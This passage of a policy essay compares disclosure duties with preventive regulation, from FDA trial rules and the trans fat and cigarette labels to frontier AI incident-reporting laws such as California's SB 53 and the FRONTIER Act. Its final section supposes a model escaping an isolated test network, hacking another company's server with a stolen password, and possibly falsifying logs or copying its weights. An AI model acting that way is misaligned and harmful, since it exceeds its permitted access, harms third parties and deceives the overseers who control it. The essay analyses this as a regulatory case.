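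Their main argument, though, is that a second trial matters less when researchers already know what a drug does in the body. A second trial guards against luck. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 6 in 10,000 chance (0.025 × 0.025) of appearing to work in two. Prasad and Makary argue that this protection mattered more when companies tested substances whose workings nobody understood. Researchers now often have that knowledge before the main trial begins, and the FDA would still require supporting evidence of this kind. They also put the cost of a main trial at $30 million to $150 million.

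The value of the second trial depends on how many of the drugs that reach this stage work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter their main trials, and each trial detects a drug that works 90 percent of the time.

| Drugs that pass, out of 1,000 tested | One trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Half really work: useful drugs passed | 450 | 405 |
| Half really work: useless drugs passed | 12.5 | 0.3 |
| One in ten really works: useful drugs passed | 90 | 81 |
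| One in ten really works: useless drugs passed | 22.5 | 0.6 |

If half the drugs work, a single trial lets through few useless ones, and a second trial wrongly rejects 45 good drugs. If only one in ten works, a fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. The case for requiring only one trial is therefore good for drugs with a well-understood target and weak for drugs against diseases in which most candidates fail. Prasad and Makary partly account for this by still asking for more trials when a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial measures only a surrogate outcome. But imatinib, the leukaemia drug they cite as deserving quick approval, received it on the basis of blood counts, which are a surrogate outcome.

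The calculation also leaves out safety. If each trial gives the drug to 1,000 people, one trial has a 63 percent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000. Two trials together have an 86 percent chance. Dropping the second trial without enlarging the first means that more of these side effects will be missed before sale. Doctors would then have to notice them in their patients, and doctors report few of the side effects they see.

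The new default changes practice less than it appears to. Since 1997 the law has allowed approval based on one trial with supporting evidence. More than half of the drugs approved in 2020 were supported by a single main trial, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Legal experts told STAT it was unclear whether the FDA could abandon the two-trial standard altogether.

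The way the agency made the change also drew criticism, including from former FDA officials in Al-Faruque's (2026) *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The International Bar Association's *FDA’s Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* argues that a change of this size called for draft guidance and public comment. The procedures that slow new safety standards are also meant to slow their removal, and the agency avoided them by making the change in a journal article.

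The shortcut also made the policy fragile. Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, and Prasad had left too. In a June law firm memo, *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, Turow (2026) noted that no formal guidance or rule supported the one-trial default and that the FDA might return to requiring two trials in most cases. In July the agency told Representative Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, that the journal announcements she had asked about did not communicate FDA policy, according to her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (DeGette, 2026). RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* identifies these as articles about a type of cell therapy and treatments with a plausible biological mechanism. The one-trial default appeared in the same informal way, so the same objection seems to apply. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, promised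 a return to conventional guidance, but he did so in an unreleased letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026).

Other changes moved towards quicker or more flexible approval. Under a voucher programme launched in June 2025, the FDA promised to review selected drugs within one to two months, and Turow counted 22 vouchers and seven approved products a year later. In September 2025 the FDA set out what evidence could show that a drug works against a very rare disease caused by a known genetic defect. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on treatments tailored to patients with ultra-rare diseases, announced in HHS's *FDA Launches Framework for Accelerating Development of Individualized Therapies for Ultra-Rare Diseases* (2026). The rare-disease measures have a stronger rationale than a general default, because a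 disease with fifty known patients has too few people for two large trials. Side-effect reports can also detect little in such cases, since a ratio calculated from a handful of patients means almost nothing.

Both drug approval and side-effect reporting depend on the FDA having enough staff. DeGette said the government's job cuts in early 2025 had eliminated 3,500 posts at the FDA, and that the agency was hiring thousands of people to fill the gaps. Fewer reviewers can mean slower or less careful approvals, and a shortage of safety staff lets side-effect reports pile up unread.

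The push for flexibility has continued since Makary left. On 14 October 2026 the FDA said it would "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner became the third person to lead the FDA in 2026 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

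## When disclosure blocks stricter rules and when it leads to them

Drug regulators still require approval before sale after six decades of collecting side-effect reports, whereas Congress relied on federal securities disclosure when it removed most state merit review in 1996. A disclosure duty can displace a preventive standard in several ways. Voters and legislators may believe that the duty has solved the problem. The statute that creates it may pre-empt stronger rules. Agency staff may process reports instead of writing or enforcing standards. Firms may feel entitled to impose a risk once they have disclosed it. Researchers have run experiments on the psychological effects, while the evidence on pre-emption and staff time comes from statutes and agency records.

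### The feeling that a problem is solved

In 2019 three behavioural scientists published six experiments on whether a mild climate measure weakens support for a strong one. The mild measure was a default rule, under which electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strong one was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon.

In the first experiment, 201 online participants imagined they were policymakers. When they could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, 70 percent chose the tax. When they could choose the tax, the default rule, both or neither, only 55 percent included the tax. A rerun with 800 people produced smaller drops, from 72 to 63 percent, and from 46 to 38 percent when the description stressed the tax's cost to consumers. Neither drop was statistically significant on its own.

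In later experiments, support for the tax fell from 45 to 26 percent when a default rule for renewable energy was also available, but did not fall when the other option was a default rule for pension saving, so the drop was not just due to reluctance to adopt two policies at once. Support for the tax was 61 percent among participants who decided on it first and 43 percent among those who had just decided on the default rule. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the default rule.

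The researchers repeated this test with 641 alumni of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76 percent when the question came first and 59 percent when it came second.

The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the default rule would achieve. In the last experiment, 60 percent supported the tax after considering the default rule. Support for the tax rose to 72 percent if they also read that the rule would have only a small effect on total emissions, and to 73 percent if they read that the revenue could reduce other taxes. About four in five still supported the default rule.

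A default rule is not a disclosure duty, but both are cheap and visible responses to a problem. A bigger obstacle to applying the results to legislation is that participants made a hypothetical choice in a few minutes, without parties, donors or constituents. In a real debate, opponents of a tax would exaggerate what the mild measure could do and supporters of the tax would point out its limits, so their arguments might partly cancel out. The experiments also ended when participants answered, whereas a disclosure law produces new information for years, some of which may increase support for a standard.

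*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned of companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. In an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explains that firms may do more than the law requires to convince these groups that new rules are unnecessary.

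The officials' answers are the best experimental evidence that displacement can affect government. But the programmes were voluntary and promised some change in conduct, while a disclosure duty is compulsory and need not change conduct at all. Legislators might find a duty to report pollution less reassuring than a promise to cut it, or more reassuring because a legal duty looks more reliable.

In two other studies, however, announcements that companies had adopted contested practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs sometimes increased public support for a law requiring the practice, depending on people's political views. An announcement can show that a problem exists and that a solution is affordable. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of firms, activists and regulators, the possibility of self-regulation delays action but also saves administrative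 costs, which is another reason not to treat every delay as a loss.

### Pre-emption and staff time

A federal law can set a minimum standard, which states may exceed, or a maximum, which they may not. State breach notification laws set no maximum for security, so legislatures were free to add data-security duties, and many did. Firms have a strong reason to accept a weak national disclosure duty if it also bars states from demanding more, because they take on a small, certain cost in exchange for protection against larger ones. This form of displacement is the easiest to detect because it is written into the statute.

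The loss of staff time is harder to see, as New York found when restaurant grading drew inspectors away from its dirtiest kitchens. Suppose an agency has 30 technical staff who each work 1,800 hours a year, and a new duty brings in 12,000 reports a year that each take three hours to check. Checking them would take 36,000 hours, the work of 20 people, leaving ten for inspections and rulemaking. If the agency accepted only the most serious quarter of the reports, it would need five people to check them, but it would lose most reports of near misses. Legislators can avoid this choice by funding the extra staff.

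### Disclosure as permission

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how people behave after disclosing a reason to distrust them. In the experiment, 147 students tried to value six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate.

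Estimators judged the value of the money in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate, but others earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value. For some of the advisers with this conflict of interest, a notice in large type under their suggestion disclosed it to the estimator. The results below come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

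| Averages | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to inflate their suggestions by about twice as much. Estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase. Suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between the advice and the estimates widened by only about $2.50. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

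The experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average when nobody disclosed it and $255,394 when they had to disclose it themselves. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that estimators again earned less after disclosure.

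In one experiment, advisers earned a reward if the person they advised chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52 percent of people followed the advice if they did not know about the reward, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt awkward about rejecting it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The increase was much smaller when people learned of the reward privately from someone else. Having a regulator publish information about a firm may therefore protect customers better than having the firm disclose it to them directly.

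Disclosure had the opposite effect when advisers could avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first confirmed the earlier result with a dot-counting game, and then let 101 advisers choose whether to accept a payment scheme that rewarded bad advice. Without disclosure, 63 percent accepted it, but only 33 percent did if they would have to disclose it. On average, advisers who faced disclosure overstated the number of dots by about 8, compared with 62 for the others. With disclosure, the share of advice recipients who estimated correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent.

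These results apply best to professionals who advise clients face to face. The field evidence on doctors is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins fell after Massachusetts required disclosure of drug companies' payments to prescribers. But a 2012 federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. Another study found that in states with public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Doctors can easily give up small gifts, but those who keep a large payment have to disclose it anyway.

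The results apply less directly to a company that reports to a regulator, since a regulator does not have to take the company's advice. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice properly only when they received unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which and could see that the biased advice was wrong. An agency with its own inspectors comes close to meeting these conditions, but one that only files what companies send is more like the estimators in the coin jar experiment, with little to check the advice against.

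### How reports lead to standards

Disclosure can also make a preventive standard more likely. Reports can reveal a pattern, as when a rise in large health data breaches prompted federal officials to propose a stricter security rule. They can also supply the evidence a standard needs. California's attorney general used breach reports to spell out what "reasonable" security requires. An agency that has to show a significant risk, as OSHA does, can use incident records to estimate how often workers are hurt and to identify which precautions the safer firms take.

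A disclosure duty can also build political support for regulation. Researchers, journalists and campaigners who use the published figures have a reason to defend the duty and to ask for more. Firms that have already dealt with a problem lose little from a rule that requires all firms to do so, and may welcome it because it imposes the same cost on their competitors.

A disclosure duty may also create an agency, or give an existing one staff who understand the industry. In *Finding a Better Disinfectant*, Plume (2021) points out that Brandeis's remark about sunlight goes on to call electric light "the most efficient policeman", and takes this to mean active intervention by regulators. Plume's preferred model is bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which has supervised national banks since the Civil War, could examine any document in a bank and, in extreme cases,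 revoke its charter. Plume would have other large companies report confidentially to regulators that supervise them similarly.

Confidential reports would strengthen the agency but do little to build public support for a standard, because campaigners cannot cite figures they have not seen. Published figures could build that support, but they would have little regulatory effect if no agency had the power to act on them. A duty to report fully to the regulator, combined with published totals, would partly avoid both problems.

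### Trans fat, from a label to removal

Food manufacturers make partially hydrogenated oils by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil, which makes it more solid and slower to spoil. The process also creates trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. In 1994 a consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, petitioned the FDA to require trans fat on nutrition labels. The agency adopted that requirement in 2003, and manufacturers had to comply from January 2006.

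Each label gave the amount of trans fat in that product, so a company that changed its recipe could print a lower number than its competitors, or zero if a serving contained less than half a gram. According to Mondaq's *FDA Makes Final Determination on Partially Hydrogenated Oils*, the FDA estimated that trans fat consumption fell by about 78 percent between 2003 and 2012 and credited the labelling rule and the industry's new recipes. Mintz (2015), a law firm, also lists recommendations from the Institute of Medicine, greater consumer awareness and local bans as causes. New York City, for example, voted in 2006 to remove most artificial trans fat from restaurant food, which the federal label did not cover.

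Campaigners kept asking the FDA to go further. Fred Kummerow, a biochemist who had studied trans fat for decades, petitioned for a ban in 2009 and sued the agency in 2013, at 98, because it had not responded. Three months later the FDA announced a tentative decision against partially hydrogenated oils.

American law requires approval before sale for food additives but exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe. In its *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2015), the FDA concluded that experts no longer agreed that the oils were safe. The oils therefore became food additives, and manufacturers had three years to remove them or obtain approval for limited uses, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *FDA Announces Final Determination that Partially Hydrogenated Oils are Not GRAS*. The FDA had a much easier task than OSHA faces with a workplace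 chemical, because it did not have to show that the industry could afford the change, and manufacturers had to prove safety once the expert consensus had gone.

Food Safety Magazine (2023) gives 1 January 2021 as the last compliance date. When the FDA (2023) removed the remaining references to the oils from its regulations, it received no significant objections. By then most companies had long since changed their recipes.

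The American trans fat label is good evidence that a label can make a later ban easier. It is weaker evidence that the label caused the ban, because the scientific case against trans fat was also growing. The label may even have delayed the ban. Denmark limited industrial trans fat in food in 2003, the year the FDA chose labels, but the FDA did not order the removal of partially hydrogenated oils, the main source, until 2015. It expected that removing the oils still in use would prevent thousands of heart attacks and deaths each year.

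### Cigarettes, from a label to a limit on regulators

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the FTC adopted a rule that would have required packs and advertisements to warn that smoking can cause death from cancer and other diseases. A single mild national label suited cigarette makers better than this rule or the different warnings that states might require.

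In the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, Congress required every cigarette pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. The law barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1969, any health warning in advertisements.

The law therefore replaced a stronger disclosure duty with a weaker one. It did not directly displace a preventive standard, since no agency was proposing to regulate the cigarette itself. States could still tax cigarettes and, later, ban smoking in workplaces. The law also left room for the FCC to require broadcasters that ran cigarette commercials to give airtime to the case against smoking, as it did in 1967, because this was not a warning in an advertisement.

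As the July 1969 expiry date in the 1965 law approached, the FCC proposed a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising and the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements. Congress had to act or let the agencies go ahead. Its next law, signed in 1970, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio and changed the pack warning to state that smoking "is dangerous". But it also stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time without an expiry date.

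In 1992 the Supreme Court extended pre-emption to lawsuits, ruling that the newer law barred smokers from suing over the lack of fuller warnings in cigarette advertisements after 1969, although they could still sue for fraud. This made the warning partly the kind of legal defence that Willis criticises in other disclosure laws.

The label also weakened the case for regulating the product. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes because they deliver nicotine, and issued rules to keep them from minors. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in 2000, partly because Congress had dealt with tobacco through a separate series of laws, beginning with the 1965 Act, that left no room for the FDA. Congress let the FDA set standards for tobacco products in 2009, 44 years after the first warning law.

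Much of that delay would probably have happened without the label. Tobacco companies had powerful allies in Congress, which in 1976 also stopped the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating cigarettes after a court had found that it could. The label's own effect is clearest in the two court rulings, where judges relied on the warning laws.

### Why the outcomes differed

The FDA already controlled which additives could go into food, while no federal agency had clear authority over cigarettes. A food company could also improve its label by removing trans fat, much as advisers avoided a disclosure by turning down the payment. Every cigarette pack carried the same warning, so making a less harmful product did not improve a company's label. Cities could ban trans fat in restaurants, which showed that kitchens could manage without it, but states could not require a stronger warning on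 cigarette packs.

The products also differed. Food manufacturers could replace the oils at a modest cost and keep selling the same biscuits, but a standard that removed the danger from cigarettes would have ended most of the industry. Cigarette makers would have fought such a standard under any disclosure law, so the comparison does not show that pre-emption alone decided the outcome.

The table lists the conditions that these cases suggest. It includes the airport near misses because neither label dealt with sudden accidents. Nobody has tested the conditions on a representative sample of laws. The evidence is strongest for pre-emption, which courts enforced in written rulings, and weakest for near misses, where the example is a failure to use the reports.

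| Condition | Escalation is more likely if | Displacement is more likely if | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | A regulator with power over the product receives it, and the public sees at least a summary | It goes only to the public, or to an agency without that power | The FDA could withdraw the oils' exemption from approval, but had no accepted power over cigarettes until 2009 |
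| Whether they can act on it | Readers can switch products and firms can remove the hazard | Readers have little choice, or every firm carries the same warning | Food companies changed their recipes to print a lower number, while cigarette packs all carried one warning |
| Whether the law pre-empts stronger rules | It sets a minimum that states and agencies can exceed | It sets a maximum, especially one without an end date | New York banned trans fat in restaurants, while no state could strengthen the pack warning |
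| Whether a review date or trigger exists | An expiry date, deadline or enforceable petition forces a decision | The duty continues until somebody chooses to reopen it | The 1969 expiry date preceded the broadcast advertising ban, and a lawsuit preceded the FDA's decision on trans fat |
| Whether it covers near misses | Firms report them and an agency has staff to analyse them | Firms report only actual harm, or nobody analyses the near misses | The FAA did not act on its near-miss records before the Potomac collision |

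## What frontier AI incident-reporting laws and bills require

California's frontier AI law counts few near misses as incidents, and the office that receives the reports cannot order a developer to change a model. Both limits make escalation less likely. The leading federal bill would do better on both, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

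A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

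The framework must explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, decides whether to release a model, and protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models. But the law leaves the content of these practices to the developer. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the final votes, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for them.

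SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which makes this part of the law a weak management rule. No agency has to judge whether a framework is adequate, and a developer that writes a vague one makes few commitments it could breach.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model, including information such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

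Incident reports go to the same office. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report its date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act's fines apply only to large ones. Members of the public may report incidents too, and the act protects employees responsible for safety who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

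### How legislators narrowed SB 53

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none, but legislators changed it a great deal afterwards. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and others said they would oppose it unless it was amended. The AI developer Anthropic supported it. The Assembly committee lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

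Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, which was raised from $100 million. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but had to send the state confidential summaries.

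The change that matters most for near misses was to the definition of an incident. Legislators limited some categories to events that actually cause harm, which left four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
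- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable without causing harm. The theft of a dangerous model's weights does not have to be reported until somebody is hurt, by which time it is too late for officials to prevent the injury.

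### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

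In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, a frontier AI bill that requires incident reports. According to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill's main distinguishing feature is independent third-party audits, a kind of check that California had dropped.

The European Union's AI Act combines reporting with preventive duties. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and keep the models secure. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

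A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Those that sign it agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to file a first incident report by a deadline that ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The provider makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, but the AI Office can ask for evidence, evaluate the model itself, and require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

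### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal began as a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check a developer's safety practices. Its frontier AI provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four other members on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

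The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as California. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in training efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they allow developers to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

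As in California, large developers would publish a framework and comply with it, but the Under Secretary would first set minimum requirements for its content. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish the audit report with redactions. Developers could also redact their transparency reports, but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Large developers would have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. Registration resembles a licence, but developers would not have to show that their models are safe, only identify themselves, their owners and their contacts, and pay a fee.

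The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has the same four categories as California's, three of which require harm there, but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four categories therefore require no harm. Developers would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a report filed 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million.

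#### Outside verification

Very large developers would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response is adequate.

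The bill defines "good enough" safeguards loosely. They pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. Its safeguards would pass even if the developer could add a $10 million safeguard that halved that chance, preventing $2.5 billion of expected harm. Shavell's model of accidents would require the additional safeguard.

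The verifiers' independence is another weak point, because developers would choose and pay them, much as Enron paid its auditor. To address this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, a yearly review of the verification market by the Government Accountability Office, and the loss of a verifier's licence if models it has approved prove inadequately protected. But it would also shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing proof. The threat of losing a licence would therefore have to provide most of the deterrence that liability provides for securities auditors.

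Under the section on verification, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The section does not itself require a developer to carry out a verifier's recommendations, so much of the preventive effect would depend on those rules, which would be due 180 days after enactment. Very large developers would then need a verifier one year after the first one with room for a client was licensed. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials met every deadline, developers might not need a verifier until mid-2028. CISA's rule on cyber incidents is overdue, which suggests that it could take longer.

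#### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest preventive power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

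The same section would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so an agency could not do so under another law with a looser test.

Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November 2026, with full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Parts of the July text may therefore be out of date.

### The SAFE AI Act and bills on testing

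Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a rival bipartisan bill on the same day. According to the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. It would let states adopt stronger protections, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The announcement does not define an incident or give a deadline for reporting one. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released draft text on 2 December.

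Other members of Congress want the government to examine models before release. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the most powerful developers submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would set up pre-release testing and create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defines a frontier model by how well it performs tasks that pose serious risks, not by computing power. This definition can cover capable models trained with less computing power, but it leaves developers less certain whether the bill would apply to them.

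Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes a narrower proposal that would require companies to disclose unauthorised access to model weights and incidents involving potential chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats.

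### Reporting duties compared

The table covers the laws and bills with the clearest reporting duties. None of the US measures was federal law by early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty | What officials may do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger to life is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Review the report, pass it on and publish yearly totals. The attorney general may sue |
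| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Incidents defined much as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Publish a yearly report. The attorney general may sue |
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, with first reports in 2 to 15 days under the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Evaluate the model, require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw it |
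| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Four kinds of incident, one of which requires harm | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if danger to life is imminent | $1 million per violation per day | Order a new assessment of a very large developer. The Secretary may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
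| SAFE AI Act, as announced in November 2026 | Frontier AI companies | Incidents, not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Civil penalties, amount not stated | Stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger |

Most of these laws and bills also impose duties unrelated to incidents. Some require disclosure, others are preventive, and a few are hard to classify.

| Provision | Kind | Where it appears |
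|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and a transparency report | Disclosure | California, FRONTIER Act |
| Comply with the published framework | Preventive, but the developer chooses most of the content | California, and the FRONTIER Act with official minimum requirements |
| Report incidents and risks from internal use | Disclosure | California, FRONTIER Act |
| Register before operating | Disclosure, although the developer may not operate without it | FRONTIER Act |
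| Hire an outside auditor | Disclosure that helps to enforce the framework | Illinois, FRONTIER Act |
| Hire a licensed verifier | Disclosure, and preventive where regulations make its recommendations binding | FRONTIER Act |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks, and secure the model | Preventive | EU AI Act |
| Obey an order to suspend or restrict a model | Preventive | EU AI Act, FRONTIER Act |

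### A model that escapes and hurts nobody

Suppose a developer is testing a new model's hacking skills on an isolated network. The model finds a way out, uses a stolen password to enter another company's server and reads some files. Engineers notice two hours later and shut the model down. Nobody is hurt, and the other company spends $200,000 checking its systems.

Members of Congress were already discussing similar events in 2026. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted to add wording on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A containment rule would be preventive because it would apply before a model got out.

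In California, the developer would normally have nothing to report. It lost control of the model, but the law counts only a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The $200,000 charge is far below the $1 billion that would make the event a catastrophe. The model might have copied its own weights to the other company's server, but that also counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

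A report would be due if the model had also deceived its developer, for example by falsifying its activity log, and the deception showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but a hacking test is not designed to elicit false logs, so the exception probably would not apply. If the model escaped without hiding anything, the escape might still appear in the developer's next confidential summary of internal risks, but only if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

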